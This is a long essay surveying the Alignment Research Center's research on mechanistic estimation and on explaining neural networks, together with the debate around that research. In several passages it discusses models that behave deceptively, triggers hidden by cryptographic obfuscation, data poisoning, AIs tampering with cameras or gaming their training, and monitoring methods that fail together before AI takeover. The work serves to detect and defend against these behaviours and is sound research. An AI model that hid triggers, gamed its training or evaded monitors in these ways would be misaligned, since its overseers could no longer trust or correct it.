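The discrepancy could also be an accident. Perhaps only ten of the 100 bits affect the output, and the circuit outputs 1 for 502 of their 1,024 combinations, rather than 512, for no reason. But π can specify which ten bits matter, and *G* can then check all 1,024 combinations. If it has time for only 512, it checks those and assumes that the rest split evenly, which is slightly better than sampling. This is also why ARC's general conjecture is only that estimators can match sampling. If a network's behaviour is partly accidental, even a perfect explanation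 leaves some brute-force checking to do.

So the principle allows some things to have no reason, as long as they can be checked within the budget that sampling would use.

### Half-spaces and other random products

ARC has tested the principle on computations with random parameters. The first problem was to take *k* random directions in *n*-dimensional space and find the probability that another random direction makes an angle of at most 90 degrees with all of them. Each of the *k* directions cuts the space in half, so the problem is to measure the overlap of *k* half-spaces. This is equivalent to finding how often a one-layer ReLU network outputs all zeros.

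ARC's estimator takes the half-spaces one at a time. After each one, it replaces the exact shape of the overlap so far with its best low-degree polynomial approximation. The degree *d* is the largest for which *n*^*d* ≤ 1/ε², so with *n* = 1,000 dimensions and a budget of 1/ε² = 1,000,000 samples, *d* = 2. The obvious way to fit these polynomials takes about 1/ε⁴ steps, which is far too slow. ARC reduced this to about 1/ε², apart from logarithmic factors, by using a more suitable family of polynomials.

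The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* extends this method to other quantities of the form

*M*(*c*, *x*) = *F*(*c*₁, *x*) · *F*(*c*₂, *x*) · … · *F*(*c*ₖ, *x*),

where the *c*ᵢ are random. For half-spaces, each factor is 1 if *x* lies in the half-space and 0 otherwise. For a random logical formula, each factor is 1 if *x* satisfies one clause, and the average of the product gives the number of solutions. The estimator alternates between two steps. It multiplies in one more factor exactly, and then it simplifies the result so that it doesn't become unmanageable. When it simplifies, it keeps the information most likely to matter for the factors still to come, which is possible because their distribution is known.

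These estimators match or beat sampling, up to logarithmic factors, for half-spaces and logical formulas. They trail sampling by more than that for the permanents of random matrices of 0s and 1s, where a permanent is like a determinant without the minus signs. ARC also has no general solution for half-spaces whose directions are spread unevenly through the space.

### Wide random networks

The strongest result so far concerns multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the simplest kind of neural network, in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of such a network without running it on any inputs. The weights are random, but the method uses their actual values, and its estimate must be accurate for that particular network.

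Their method is *cumulant propagation*. Cumulants are numbers that summarize a probability distribution. The first-order cumulants are the averages and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Those of higher order measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve, for which they are all zero. The estimator works through the network as follows:

1. It starts with the cumulants of the inputs, which follow independent bell curves with an average of 0 and a variance of 1.
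2. Where the network multiplies by a matrix of weights, it computes the cumulants of the resulting sums.
3. Where the network applies an activation function, it approximates the function by a polynomial, computes the new cumulants from that, and drops those above a chosen order *K*.
4. After the last layer, it returns the first-order cumulants, which are its estimates of the average outputs.

A network small enough to solve by hand shows both the idea and its weakness. Its inputs are *z*₁ and *z*₂, and its output is ReLU(*a*₁ − *a*₂/2), where *a*₁ = ReLU(*z*₁) and *a*₂ = ReLU(*z*₂). Each *a* has an average of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34, so *a*₁ − *a*₂/2 has an average of 0.20 and a variance of 0.43. If it followed a bell curve, the average output would be 0.372, but the true value is 0.323. The estimate is off because *a*₁ − *a*₂/2 is exactly 0 a quarter of the time, which never happens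 with a bell curve. In a wide network, each sum has hundreds of terms, so it comes much closer to a bell curve, and higher-order cumulants capture most of the remaining difference.

Wu and colleagues had to treat some cumulants with special care. The covariance of two different neurons is typically about 1/√*n* in a network of width *n*, so errors in handling it shrink as the network gets wider. A neuron's covariance with itself, its variance, doesn't shrink. When the researchers removed the corrections for such repeated neurons, the error stopped falling with width, and the method no longer did as well as sampling.

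For a fixed number of layers, sampling takes time of order *n*²/ε² to reach a squared error of order ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their best estimator needs only *n*/ε², provided that ε² is at most of order 1/*n*². The proof covers activation functions that are polynomials, and the researchers believe they could extend it to others. They tested ReLU networks in experiments, with sampling on about 17 billion inputs as the reference. At a width of 256, the best versions compared with sampling as follows:

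| Hidden layers | Squared error for the same amount of computation |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times smaller |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times smaller |
| 8 | Larger once the estimator tracks cumulants up to order 4 |

The estimator did especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last activation function in a network with four hidden layers so that it outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3, and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that this input exceeds 3. Sampling with 5,695 samples is worse than guessing zero when the probability is below about 1 in 5,700. The estimator's typical error was under 30% for probabilities a hundred times smaller. This matters for ARC's plan because a catastrophe is much more worrying if developers can't find it by sampling.

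Nobody knows whether an estimator can match sampling when the number of layers grows without bound, or when the network stays narrow and the required precision keeps increasing. The comparison counts arithmetic operations. Measured by running time, the estimator often does worse than sampling, though ARC has not seriously tried to optimize it. ARC has since launched a public contest, the White-Box Estimation Challenge, to improve on these methods.

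A more basic limit is that none of these problems needs an explanation. When all the parameters are random, there is no structure for π to describe, and *G* works without it. The experiments therefore show that reasoning from structure can beat sampling, which was far from obvious, but they hardly test the claim that every structured computation *has* a suitable explanation. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares its result to part of the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be keeping the estimate accurate as training changes the weights, which the researchers expect to be much harder.

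### A mathematical claim with inductive support

The matching sampling principle is a mathematical bet about all computations, and it goes far beyond what the experiments support. Wu and colleagues point out that the principle would let someone estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play, just by reasoning about the rules and the two programs' strategies.

The reasons for believing it, however, come from the record of science rather than from mathematics. *Returning to ARC* gives the examples of a simulation in which billiard balls gather on one side of the table and a search algorithm that should succeed 1% of the time but succeeds 99% of the time. In essentially every such case, Christiano writes, people have eventually understood the result well enough for their analysis to agree roughly with the experiment. Physicists expect an unexplained phenomenon to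 make sense after enough research.

This is an inference from cases people have seen to cases they haven't, which ARC forbids its estimators to make. ARC could reply that Winer allows learning from samples of nature because nobody has optimized nature to fool us, and that the same is true of mathematics. But the record may still be unrepresentative because mathematicians choose their problems. They prefer questions that look as if they have satisfying answers, and drop those that lead nowhere.

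One commenter on *A computational no-coincidence principle* objected to this bet, citing Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, that the only way to find out what many simple systems do is to run them. On this view, most mathematical truths are arbitrary. For example, if a randomly chosen program stops after exactly 100 steps, there is nothing to explain. The commenter also cited Gödel's speed-up theorem, which implies that some short statements have only astronomically long proofs, and argued that it would itself be an enormous coincidence if every outrageous pattern had a reason.

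ARC's researchers replied that a reason can be an informal argument and doesn't have to be a proof. The commenter objected that any precise system of informal arguments would have its own blind spots. Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, gave a better answer, which was to compare how surprising a coincidence is with how long its description is. Ten bits can describe about 1,000 possibilities. If each had a 1% chance of being true, we should expect about ten to be true for no reason. A coincidence needs an explanation only if it is too unlikely to turn up among the possibilities that can be described in as many bits.

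Neyman's property *P* is meant to pass this test. One way he suggests to build random circuits uses *n*² layers of *n* gates. For *n* = 20, it takes roughly 231,000 bits to specify such a circuit, so there are at most about 2²³¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. The chance that a random shuffle has property *P* is e^(−2²⁰), or about 2^(−1,513,000). Even among all those circuits, we shouldn't expect a single one to have the property by accident. (For *n* = 10 the same count gives about 2²⁶⁰⁰⁰ circuits and a chance of 2⁻¹⁴⁷⁷, so there could be a great many accidental cases, but a statement about polynomial growth isn't affected by small *n*.)

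Hilton's reply answers the objection that some truths hold for no reason, since the conjecture allows for such truths. But a reason might exist and be too long to write down, or there might be no single language that can express all the reasons. The calculation doesn't rule this out, because it only shows that accidents are too unlikely to be believed, and a circuit that isn't an accident might still have a structure that no short advice can convey to *V*.

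Neyman doubts that anyone will settle this bet with a proof. If the conjecture is true, he thinks it is probably independent of the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has property *P* by luck. A disproof may also be hard to find. One commenter noted that a proof that a particular family of circuits has the property could be used as the advice, so the family would not be a counterexample. ARC's researchers replied that someone might still show that every *V* fails on some circuit without identifying the circuit. The matching sampling principle is even harder to refute, because a defender can always dispute whether an estimator is mechanistic.

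In practice, evidence for or against the bet will come from attempts to explain particular computations. Neyman writes that if the conjecture is false, ARC might lose faith that neural networks are explainable and change direction. The most striking unexplained regularities are the abilities of trained networks. Christiano's example is that nobody can analyse how GPT-5.6 works and predict from that how often it solves simple mathematics problems. He thinks such models differ from billiard balls and prime numbers only in being far more complex. A sceptic could reply that the record of successful explanations is strong everywhere except for trained networks, which are what ARC needs to explain.

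## The bet that explanations can be found at about the cost of training

Developers have to find an explanation before they can use it. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano considers the bet that explanations can be found much riskier than the bet that they exist.

### An explainer that runs alongside training

The main form of the matching sampling principle says only that every set of parameters θ has a good explanation π. ARC has another form, "train and explain", that also says where π comes from. A training algorithm turns a random seed *s* into a network, and an explaining algorithm turns the same seed into an explanation:

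θ = train(*s*), π = explain(*s*).

The seed sets the chance elements of training, so an explainer that has it can follow training from start to finish.

The principle claims that every architecture has an estimator *G*, and that every training algorithm has an explaining algorithm that takes at most a constant times as long. As before, *G* must be mechanistic and take at most a constant times as long as 1/ε² runs of the network. Its error must satisfy

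E_*c*,*s*[(*G*(θ, π, *c*, ε) − E_*x*[*M*_θ(*c*, *x*)])²] ≤ ε² · E_*c*,*s*[Var_*x*[*M*_θ(*c*, *x*)]].

The average now runs over seeds as well as contexts, so the estimate may be poor after an unlucky training run.

ARC pictures the explainer building up π while gradient descent builds up structure in θ. It wants π to be at most a constant times as long as θ, partly so that an update of π takes about as long as an update of θ.

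The explaining algorithm may depend on the training algorithm but not on the seed. Researchers would have to invent it once for each training method and could then use it for every network trained that way. Even if the principle is true, they might not manage to invent it.

If explaining a network takes as long as training it, the developer's cost doubles. ARC calls this an alignment tax of 100% and "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe". The 2021 report was stricter and allowed solutions to add only a little to the cost of training. The formal principle would allow even an explainer that took 50 times as long as training, which few developers would pay for. Even if the principle were proved, someone would still have to measure how long explaining takes relative to training to settle the bet on cost.

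### Why finished weights may be unreadable

Explaining a network after training would be simpler, but Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center argues from cryptography that it may be hopeless in the worst case. Most cryptographers believe that *indistinguishability obfuscation* is possible. This is a way of scrambling a program so that it still works but its code no longer reveals how. More exactly, if two programs of the same length behave identically on every input, nobody can efficiently tell which one a scrambled version came from.

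Suppose a program outputs "safe" for every input except one secret password of 200 bits. A random input matches the password with probability 2⁻²⁰⁰, but anyone who reads the original code can see it. The code can be scrambled so that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody can efficiently tell the program from one that has no password. If a network's weights can hide a trigger this well, no practical analysis of the weights will find it.

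Someone who watched the programmer type in the password would know it even after the code was obfuscated. ARC would therefore get around obfuscation by watching training and recording each piece of structure as it enters the weights. Winer's rough idea is that whenever the model learns something, the explainer adds it to π. This might be a chemical fact, such as that some compounds improve refrigerators but destroy the ozone layer, or a rule of thumb for the board game Go. If a harmful plan relies on the chemical fact, the estimator has that fact too. Some people have asked Winer whether this amounts to training a second model that is honest by construction, and he thinks that is loosely correct.

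A commenter on *Returning to ARC* called the plan a bet on P = NP, which roughly means that whenever people can check a solution quickly, they can also find one quickly. The reply was that the plan might well fail but has little to do with P = NP. The train-and-explain principle suggests why, since the explainer also has access to the process that produced θ and doesn't have to find π from θ alone, which might be hopeless.

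ARC has thereby changed what counts as the worst case. Under the main principle, the breaker may choose any weights, and π only has to exist. Under train and explain, the breaker may choose any training algorithm, even one designed to write a scrambled program into the weights. But the explainer can observe the training, so the breaker may not present finished weights of unknown origin.

However, developers do present such weights. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, imagines a company that only wants to adjust a base model it trained years earlier. As he understood ARC's position, this could make the plan fail, and ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch. The explainer would have to start during pretraining, when the model is only learning to predict text. Its explanation of why the model predicts text well would have to be general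 enough that little extra work could turn it into an explanation of why the model's plans keep a diamond safe.

### Explanations as compressed networks

ARC's best guess is that π should be a kind of compression. If a network has structure that would mislead an estimator built for random networks, then someone who understands the structure should be able to describe the network more briefly. ARC sketches a method based on this:

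1. Find an estimator that works without advice on every network that has no shorter description from which a program can quickly rebuild it.
2. For any other network, let π be such a shorter description.
3. Apply the estimator to π instead of θ.

Winer's example is AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine the whole network, so it has a very short description. But rebuilding the network from this description means repeating the training. Winer suggests that π might therefore be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before.

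The Alignment Research Center (ARC) doesn't think the method works quite as stated. A network might begin by computing a one-way function of its own weights, meaning one that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The weights could then look random even though the function's output, which the network uses for the rest of its computation, has structure. ARC is also unsure whether an explainer could learn a compression as fast as gradient descent learns the network.

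### Results on trained networks

ARC's methods for random networks track averages, variances and the lowest-order departures from a bell curve. Training can make higher-order departures important. Suppose *x* and *y* are independent and each is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let *z* = *xy*. All three average 0 and no two of them are correlated, yet *xyz* is always 1. An estimator that drops third-order cumulants would estimate the average of *xyz* as 0.

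A layer of 256 neurons contains about 2.8 million groups of three and 8.8 billion groups of five. If a single group of five matters, about 33 bits are enough to identify it, but a search that checks one group at a time could take billions of steps. So a very short explanation can still take a lot of computation to find. An explainer that tracked training could record the five neurons when gradient descent linked them. The Alignment Research Center hopes for advice of this kind, updated a little with each step of training.

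In 2025, ARC reported substantial progress on one simple case, a network with a single, very wide hidden layer. Its first-layer weights are random, and gradient descent trains only the second layer. ARC approximates the network by a polynomial in its inputs and puts the coefficients into the explanation, π. The coefficients fit as long as 1/ε² is smaller than the width of the hidden layer, and ARC believes an explainer could learn them during training. Using the explanation looked harder than finding it, because the estimator must add up an infinite series built from these coefficients. ARC could do this by brute force only if the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input.

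ARC has also trained a student network to match another network of a different width by lowering a mechanistic estimate of the difference between them, without running either network on examples. This worked but was no better than ordinary training.

ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC has worked longest on those that read a sequence of numbers and output the position of the second largest:

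| Numbers in the sequence | Parameters | Accuracy | What ARC achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | Full understanding |
| 3 | 32 | 98.5% | An estimate about as efficient as sampling, and more or less full understanding |
| 10 | 432 | 95.3% | Partial understanding, but no estimate that competes with sampling |

The smallest network shows what success looks like. With only two numbers, *x*₀ and *x*₁, the second largest is the smaller one. A perfect network needs two hidden neurons, which end up holding ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₀) and ReLU(*x*₀ − *x*₁), and it picks the position by checking which is larger. The trained network comes close to this. Where its errors occur, it checks the sign of *a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁, and *a*₀ and *a*₁ are equal to within about one part in 2¹¹. The boundary between its two answers is therefore tilted very slightly, which gives an error rate of

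1 / (2π × 2¹¹) ≈ 1 in 13,000.

This agrees with the measured rate, and sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to get as close.

ARC judges whether an understanding is complete by counting, in bits, the surprising facts the explanation relies on. Here it counts 14 bits for the signs and sizes of weights, 4 for comparing coefficients and 22 for the near-equality of *a*₀ and *a*₁ in two regions. The understanding is complete if the total, 40 bits, is no more than the amount of selection that went into finding the network, which ARC thinks is plausible.

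Checking a network region by region stops working as networks get deeper, because the number of regions grows exponentially. In the 432-parameter network, ARC looked for meaningful neurons instead. It found one that holds the largest number before the latest one, and others that compare the latest number with similar maxima. ARC used this idea to build a 99% accurate network by hand. But ARC had explained only five of the trained network's 16 hidden neurons, and most of the others were too densely connected for the same approach. ARC would regard an estimate that matches sampling on most of the larger AlgZoo networks as a major research breakthrough. A trillion-parameter model is more than two billion times as large as the 432-parameter network.

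A commenter on *Returning to ARC* reported a tool for calculating this network's accuracy from its weights. It gave 95.3019%, exactly the figure obtained by sampling. But sampling needs about 45 billion inputs to determine the accuracy to within one part in a million. An exact match suggests that both figures come from the same inputs, in which case the tool has sorted the observed errors instead of predicting their number. ARC had replied to an earlier comment that it can't yet explain even the simplest networks and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone.

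Researchers found the explanations of the smaller networks by hand, after training. Their success is evidence that explanations exist, but it hardly tests whether an algorithm can find them as fast as the network trains.

ARC's earlier work on language models gives little support either. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) describes experiments on transformers with one to four layers that tried to estimate the probability of outputs too rare to appear in random samples. Such estimates matter because a deceptive model might behave normally until it detects that the year is 2032. The best method, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the rare output and then corrects for the bias this search introduces. Extrapolating from the network's internal activations did worse, although both methods beat plain sampling. Because importance sampling has to find inputs that produce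 the rare output, it wouldn't help if the trigger were a well-hidden password.

Winer writes that ARC doesn't have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand", referring to problems where someone has to identify structure and turn it into advice. He thinks good toy examples would be a huge win and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag".

### Facts with no reason inside the network

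Matolcsi left ARC because he no longer believed in its plan. ARC recommends his objections to readers who want to examine that plan in detail. In *David Matolcsi's Shortform*, he recalls that outsiders usually needed only minutes to reach questions he couldn't answer, such as what it means for an argument to explain a behaviour.

Matolcsi's greatest worry is about what he calls *empirical regularities*. The language model GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of an election in 2008 and all the history behind it, none of which is in the network. An explainer has to accept as a brute fact that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack" in the training data. But if it may also accept "the model behaves well when we ask it to" as a brute fact, its explanation is worthless, because a model that is only pretending behaves well too. Matolcsi saw no principled way to decide which regularities an explainer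 may accept.

An ARC researcher first replied that the best argument for the research was the more limited goal of a formal framework for explanations that people can convincingly apply to neural networks. Matolcsi doubted that even this could avoid the problem. After discussing it with others, the researcher conceded that Matolcsi was basically right about any realistic use in alignment, since every model worth worrying about learns from real data. The researcher still thought it would be easier to settle what an explanation is first, but agreed that ARC should work on both questions in parallel to some extent.

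Christiano answered in 2026, after his return. He acknowledged that ARC had once expected to treat even some facts about computation as brute facts, such as a queen in chess being worth nine pawns. This was frightening because "the model tells the truth" might then be treated as a brute fact too. ARC now aims to explain *everything* in a purely computational system. Its estimator should be able to estimate how much losing a queen lowers a chess program's chance of winning against a given opponent, more accurately than someone could by playing out a set of games.

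Christiano also doesn't specify which facts about the data an explanation can treat as brute. He wants the simplest set of facts from which the network's behaviour follows. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" takes few parameters to express, but the claim that a model *M* always behaves well is about as complicated as *M* itself. Another simple fact might be that people usually answer polite questions politely. The explainer still has to work out from *M*'s weights whether *M* is polite because it learned this pattern or because it wants to pass a test.

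Christiano admits that the new position makes the plan look much more ambitious, because calling something inside the network a brute fact no longer excuses a failure to explain it. ARC could test whether it can separate the data from the machinery only after it can explain networks in purely computational settings.

### Deciding what to explain

An explainer with a limited compute budget might also spend it on the wrong things. Matolcsi imagines a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has learned no theory that connects the two. An explanation that derives both from gravity seems better than one that lists them separately. If the explainer is rewarded for better explanations, it may search for Newton's physics, which the model never learned. This could take far more compute than training did, and the budget might run out before the explainer reached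 anything about deception.

ARC usually answered that the explainer should know only as much as the model does. Matolcsi worried that this treats the model too much like a person. Like people, a model may also have many quirks whose causes it doesn't know, and an explainer could waste its budget on those quirks.

While Matolcsi was at ARC, it considered working backwards from a catastrophe detector, such as a weaker but trusted model that gets a very long time to evaluate each action. The explainer would then concentrate on whatever affects the detector's output. Matolcsi knew of no method for tracing the output back in this way. A commenter suggested formalizing the whole problem by having another neural network generate the inputs. Matolcsi replied that the generator would have learned from real data, so the explainer would have to deal with the same brute facts there.

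Another defender of the plan pointed out that gradient descent already solves a similar problem. A language model learns to memorize that "Obama" follows "Barack" but to compress thousands of facts about falling fruit into a general rule, without being told to, because this lowers the loss. If the explainer's loss were similar enough, the explainer would accept as brute facts only what the model had learned as brute facts. A sceptic answered that scheming may make no difference to a model's performance in training, yet the explainer would still have to spend effort explaining it while ignoring countless other details that also make no difference.

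Christiano replied in 2026 that the plan no longer needs anyone to decide which behaviours deserve an explanation. For a network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes the explainer can learn, during training, a single π of roughly that size that helps with typical questions about the network. A question that takes *n* bits to specify may need up to about *n* more bits of advice. π leaves out unstructured details, and the estimator gets more of them right the longer it computes.

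This removes the need to rank explanations by importance, but only if the explainer can capture all the structure that training creates, using about as much compute as training. Christiano accepts that this moves the difficulty to an earlier step. He also concedes that it leaves open which facts about the outside world to model. ARC would like these to be roughly the facts the AI learned, so apples and the Moon would stay separate if the AI had never connected them.

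### Calculators, search engines and other AIs

A model that uses tools depends on things outside its weights. If it solves problems by running Python code, an explanation of its success has to include why the Python interpreter works. If it searches the web or talks to people, the explanation also needs facts about the web or those people. Matolcsi couldn't see how ARC would explain the model's actual success using only what the model knows, since such an explanation seemed to cover only why the model *believes* it will succeed.

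Christiano says the goal is to explain real success, and that the explanation will contain facts about the environment, such as the fact that a calculator gives correct results. ARC would learn these facts with ordinary machine learning, by predicting quantities that matter at intermediate steps of the explanation. He concedes that this part has received less attention, but he feels good about it overall. He expects that if ARC fails here, it will probably also fail in well-defined environments such as a Python interpreter.

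Explanations that refer to goals are harder to handle. People expect food in a shop because the staff are competent and stocking the shelves is their job. In a world full of agents, there may be no other short explanation. But "a competent AI wants the cameras to show a diamond" explains a good picture equally well whether the AI guards the diamond or tampers with the cameras. The same problem arises if the AI builds another AI, or hires people, to protect the vault.

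Christiano agreed with this objection. If an AI builds another AI, both the first AI and its owner will be uncertain whether the new one is aligned. ARC would offer its methods to automated researchers as it does to human ones, but it doesn't promise that every later system will be aligned. This is a significant concession for the owner of the SmartVault, because one of the plans under consideration may be to build a new guard. Explaining the predictor would then show the owner only what the predictor has worked out about the guard, and the owner would have to explain the guard separately.

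### Trusting the source of the data

No analysis of a network's weights can reveal how often people ask for homework help or relationship advice, so someone has to look at a sample. ARC forbids its estimators to generalize from samples of a model's behaviour, but Winer allows them to generalize from samples of the process that generates the data. He reasons that gradient descent has heavily optimized the model's parameters to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them, while nothing has optimized the parameters of nature this way.

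An invented example shows how the two kinds of reasoning can work together. Suppose a network's inputs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown average that is actually 0, and the network outputs 1 if its input is above 3. This happens for 0.135% of inputs. Someone who estimates that rate by counting cases in 1,000 samples will see one or two, and their estimate will typically be off by about 86%. Someone who uses the same samples only to estimate the average, then calculates the rate from the bell curve and the network's rule, will typically be off by about 10%.

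The second method depends on assuming the right kind of curve. If one input in 500 comes from another source and always equals 10, the true share of inputs above 3 is about 0.33%, but the bell-curve method gives 0.14% no matter how many samples it uses.

Trusting the data source is a bet about the world. In a footnote, Winer names data poisoning as the obvious exception, since an attacker who plants a few carefully written documents in the training data has optimized the source to mislead. Text written by AI models is another exception. Gradient descent has optimized those models too, so by ARC's own argument their output is less trustworthy than data from nature.

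One part of ARC's plan may limit the damage. Besides estimating how often catastrophes occur on ordinary inputs, ARC would search for a distribution of inputs that makes them as likely as possible, and train the model to behave well on it. If the explanation of the model captures a planted trigger, this search could find the trigger even if it hardly ever appears in the data. This works only if the set of distributions ARC searches is flexible enough to include the trigger.

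More generally, Christiano concedes in the discussion under *Returning to ARC* that nobody can describe the real world formally without machine learning, so ARC will need learned hypotheses about it, and these have to generalize well. ARC therefore still makes a bet on training, though a smaller one. Christiano hopes that ARC's methods would work even if every competitive agent learns to game its training, but they would still fail if the learned hypotheses were wrong in a way that mattered.

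### A claim about scaling laws

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes the bet as "a bold hypothesis about the scaling laws for finding vs explaining phenomena". A scaling law describes how one quantity grows with another. The bet is that as a behaviour gets more complex, the compute needed to explain it stays in proportion to the compute needed to find it. He puts the chance of this at "less than 50-50".

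Small experiments could mislead researchers about this bet. Suppose the compute needed to explain a network grew as its training compute to the power of 1.2. Explaining a toy network trained with 10¹⁰ operations would take 100 times as much compute as training it, and researchers might blame an inefficient first version of their explainer. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, explaining would take about 160,000 times as much compute as training.

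Christiano is optimistic because mathematicians have found and reliably explained thousands of interesting phenomena by hand. Gradient descent now finds far more complex behaviours, and he hopes it could also find their explanations if researchers knew how to set up the search. But the history of mathematics doesn't show that explaining a phenomenon took about as much work as finding it. People knew the Fermat test for primes long before they found the Rabin–Miller test, which is also fast and can identify Carmichael numbers as composite. Mathematicians could also leave a hard problem for a later generation, whereas ARC's explainer has to finish at about the same time as training.

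This bet is easier to test than the claim that all explanations exist. ARC is betting that it can start with good methods for random networks and then adapt them to each step of training, and it acknowledges that estimation for trained networks is hard even when they are tiny. Researchers could train networks of increasing size on AlgZoo's tasks, measure how much computation an automatic explainer needs to match sampling on each, and check whether that amount stays proportional to the computation used in training. ARC can't run this test yet, because it has no automatic explainer that works on even the 432-parameter network. In the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, ARC says it is prepared to give up on any method that scales worse than training.

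## The case for worst-case research when some bets remain

ARC's 2026 plan still rests on two bets, and Christiano thinks the one on cost has a less than 50% chance of succeeding. A sceptic could ask why ARC doesn't go back to experiments, which at least let researchers find out whether their guesses are right.

Several of the original reasons for the method never depended on getting rid of every bet. Christiano has also argued more recently that ARC's bets are unlikely to fail at the same time as everyone else's.

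### Speed and early warning

Christiano and colleagues think they can check many training strategies on paper in the time it would take to implement and test one. They rejected the proposal that AI assistants do science for us in a few paragraphs, whereas an experiment would have required assistants that nobody could build in 2021. The breaker can also choose very simple cases, because a strategy that is supposed to work in every case has to work in those too. Requiring strategies to work in the worst case also shortens the search, since the builder can drop an idea as soon as the breaker finds one case where it fails.

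Many machine-learning researchers told Christiano and colleagues that theoretical work on alignment lacks feedback and is too loosely connected to real risks. The team shares much of this worry. In response, they work only with strategies and counterexamples they believe they could make precise, and they learn from the ideas that are hard to make precise. This gives them some feedback, but it comes from their own judgement, whereas the result of an experiment can surprise everyone involved.

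They also fear that a strategy which works for AI of about human ability will stop working soon after. For example, relying on people to spot bad plans may work until the AI can outsmart them in a few important fields, and then fail quickly. Experiments may give researchers no warning while models are too weak to show the failure, and once models are strong enough, there may be little time left to find another method. Theorists can study such a failure before any model is strong enough to show it.

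The research may be useful even if nobody finds a solution. According to Christiano and colleagues, some people who are optimistic about alignment hope that ELK will turn out to be easy, perhaps because the baseline works. These people can use failure stories to decide what to measure, and they can try the rejected strategies if their first choice starts to fail. The diamond dataset in the measurement-tampering benchmark shows how a failure story can become a test.

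Others hope that developers can rely on weaker AIs, whose work people can check piece by piece, until those AIs find a better approach. Anyone following this plan needs to know when to stop trusting methods such as debate. Handing alignment research over to AI systems will also be easier if humans have already done some of it, because those systems may have uneven abilities and need close supervision.

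### Preparing for a case without expecting it

Buck Shlegeris, in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), points out that people who assume the worst often mix up quite different reasons for doing so. Some of these reasons predict that the bad case will happen, while others only recommend working on it:

| Reason for assuming the worst | Does it predict the bad case? | Answer to "that's far-fetched" |
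|---|---|---|
| Something is optimizing against you | Yes | It will look for exactly such far-fetched actions |
| Most of the possible outcomes are bad | Yes | Then we should argue about the actual proportions |
| You want a solution that works in general | No | A solution to this case should also work in easier ones |
| You want your work to matter as much as possible | No | Effort makes more difference here |
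| Many unlikely things could each go wrong | No | It's still worth somebody's time to rule each one out |

If something is optimizing against you, a single rare weakness is enough, because the optimizer will find it. Gradient descent doesn't optimize for harm, so if it could produce a misaligned model, what matters is how often it would. Shlegeris admits that he confused these two situations until shortly before he wrote the post.

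In the SmartVault, the search over plans favours any plan that fools the reporter, so one good tampering plan is dangerous even if such plans are extremely rare. But when the labels are perfect, nothing selects for a dishonest reporter. Suppose one in a thousand of the reporters that fit the data were a human simulator, and training picked among them at random. ARC's breaker would still win the round, even though the owner would get an honest reporter 99.9% of the time.

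ARC therefore has to defend its rule with the argument from generality, not by predicting that gradient descent will find the human simulator. Shlegeris illustrates this argument with cryptography. The inventors of public-key encryption asked how two people could communicate privately if an eavesdropper read every message. They didn't believe anyone was doing this, but they wanted either a method that works regardless or the knowledge that people must protect their messages in some other way. This is a good reason to assume the worst unless the assumption makes the problem impossible to solve. In *My research methodology*, Christiano acknowledges that his own standard may be impossible to meet.

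The argument about making a difference supports ARC less than it seems to. Shlegeris suggests thinking of the risk of catastrophe as a logistic function of how much progress researchers make and how hard the problem is:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(progress − difficulty)).

If the risk is *p*, a small amount of progress lowers it in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*). This is 0.25 when the risk is 50% and about 0.01 when it is 1% or 99%, so the same work helps about 25 times as much at 50% as at either extreme. Someone who puts the risk at 20% should therefore give extra attention to situations worse than they expect, while someone who puts it at 80% should look at better ones. Neither has a reason to concentrate on situations where failure is almost certain.

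The last row of the table is about how small risks add up. Shlegeris doesn't think a terrorist is likely to join the people who label an AI's training data and poison it, but he guesses that about a hundred scenarios are as plausible as this one. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of happening, the probability of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or almost 10%.

### Methods that fail together

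Christiano's argument in *Returning to ARC* doesn't require anyone to care about the worst case for its own sake. He estimates a 20–30% chance that, before AI becomes broadly superhuman, existing alignment methods will break down, meaning that developers can no longer use them to get competitive work out of an AI without the AI taking over.

Christiano worries that the methods would fail together. Attempts to shape how models generalize all fail if very capable models learn to game their training whatever developers do. Monitoring fails once people can't recognize a malicious action even when someone points it out, because they can't tell whether an AI assistant has found a real threat or raised a false alarm. Nobody knows when that will happen, but Christiano expects different monitoring methods to fail at about the same time. Better tests for misalignment would reveal a problem, but developers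 would then have to fix it with the same methods or slow down.

Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose three methods each have a 25% chance of failing, and a backup has only a 10% chance of working:

| | Chance that all three methods fail | With the backup | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The methods fail independently | 1.6% | 1.4% | 0.16 points |
| The methods fail together | 25% | 22.5% | 2.5 points |

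The unpromising backup is worth 16 times as much if the other methods fail together, provided it doesn't fail for the same reason they do. Christiano thinks ARC's plan meets this condition. An ordinary loss depends only on how a model behaves in training, where a model that games its training can behave just like an honest one. ARC wants to define a loss that also depends on what the model would do in situations nobody can create in the laboratory.

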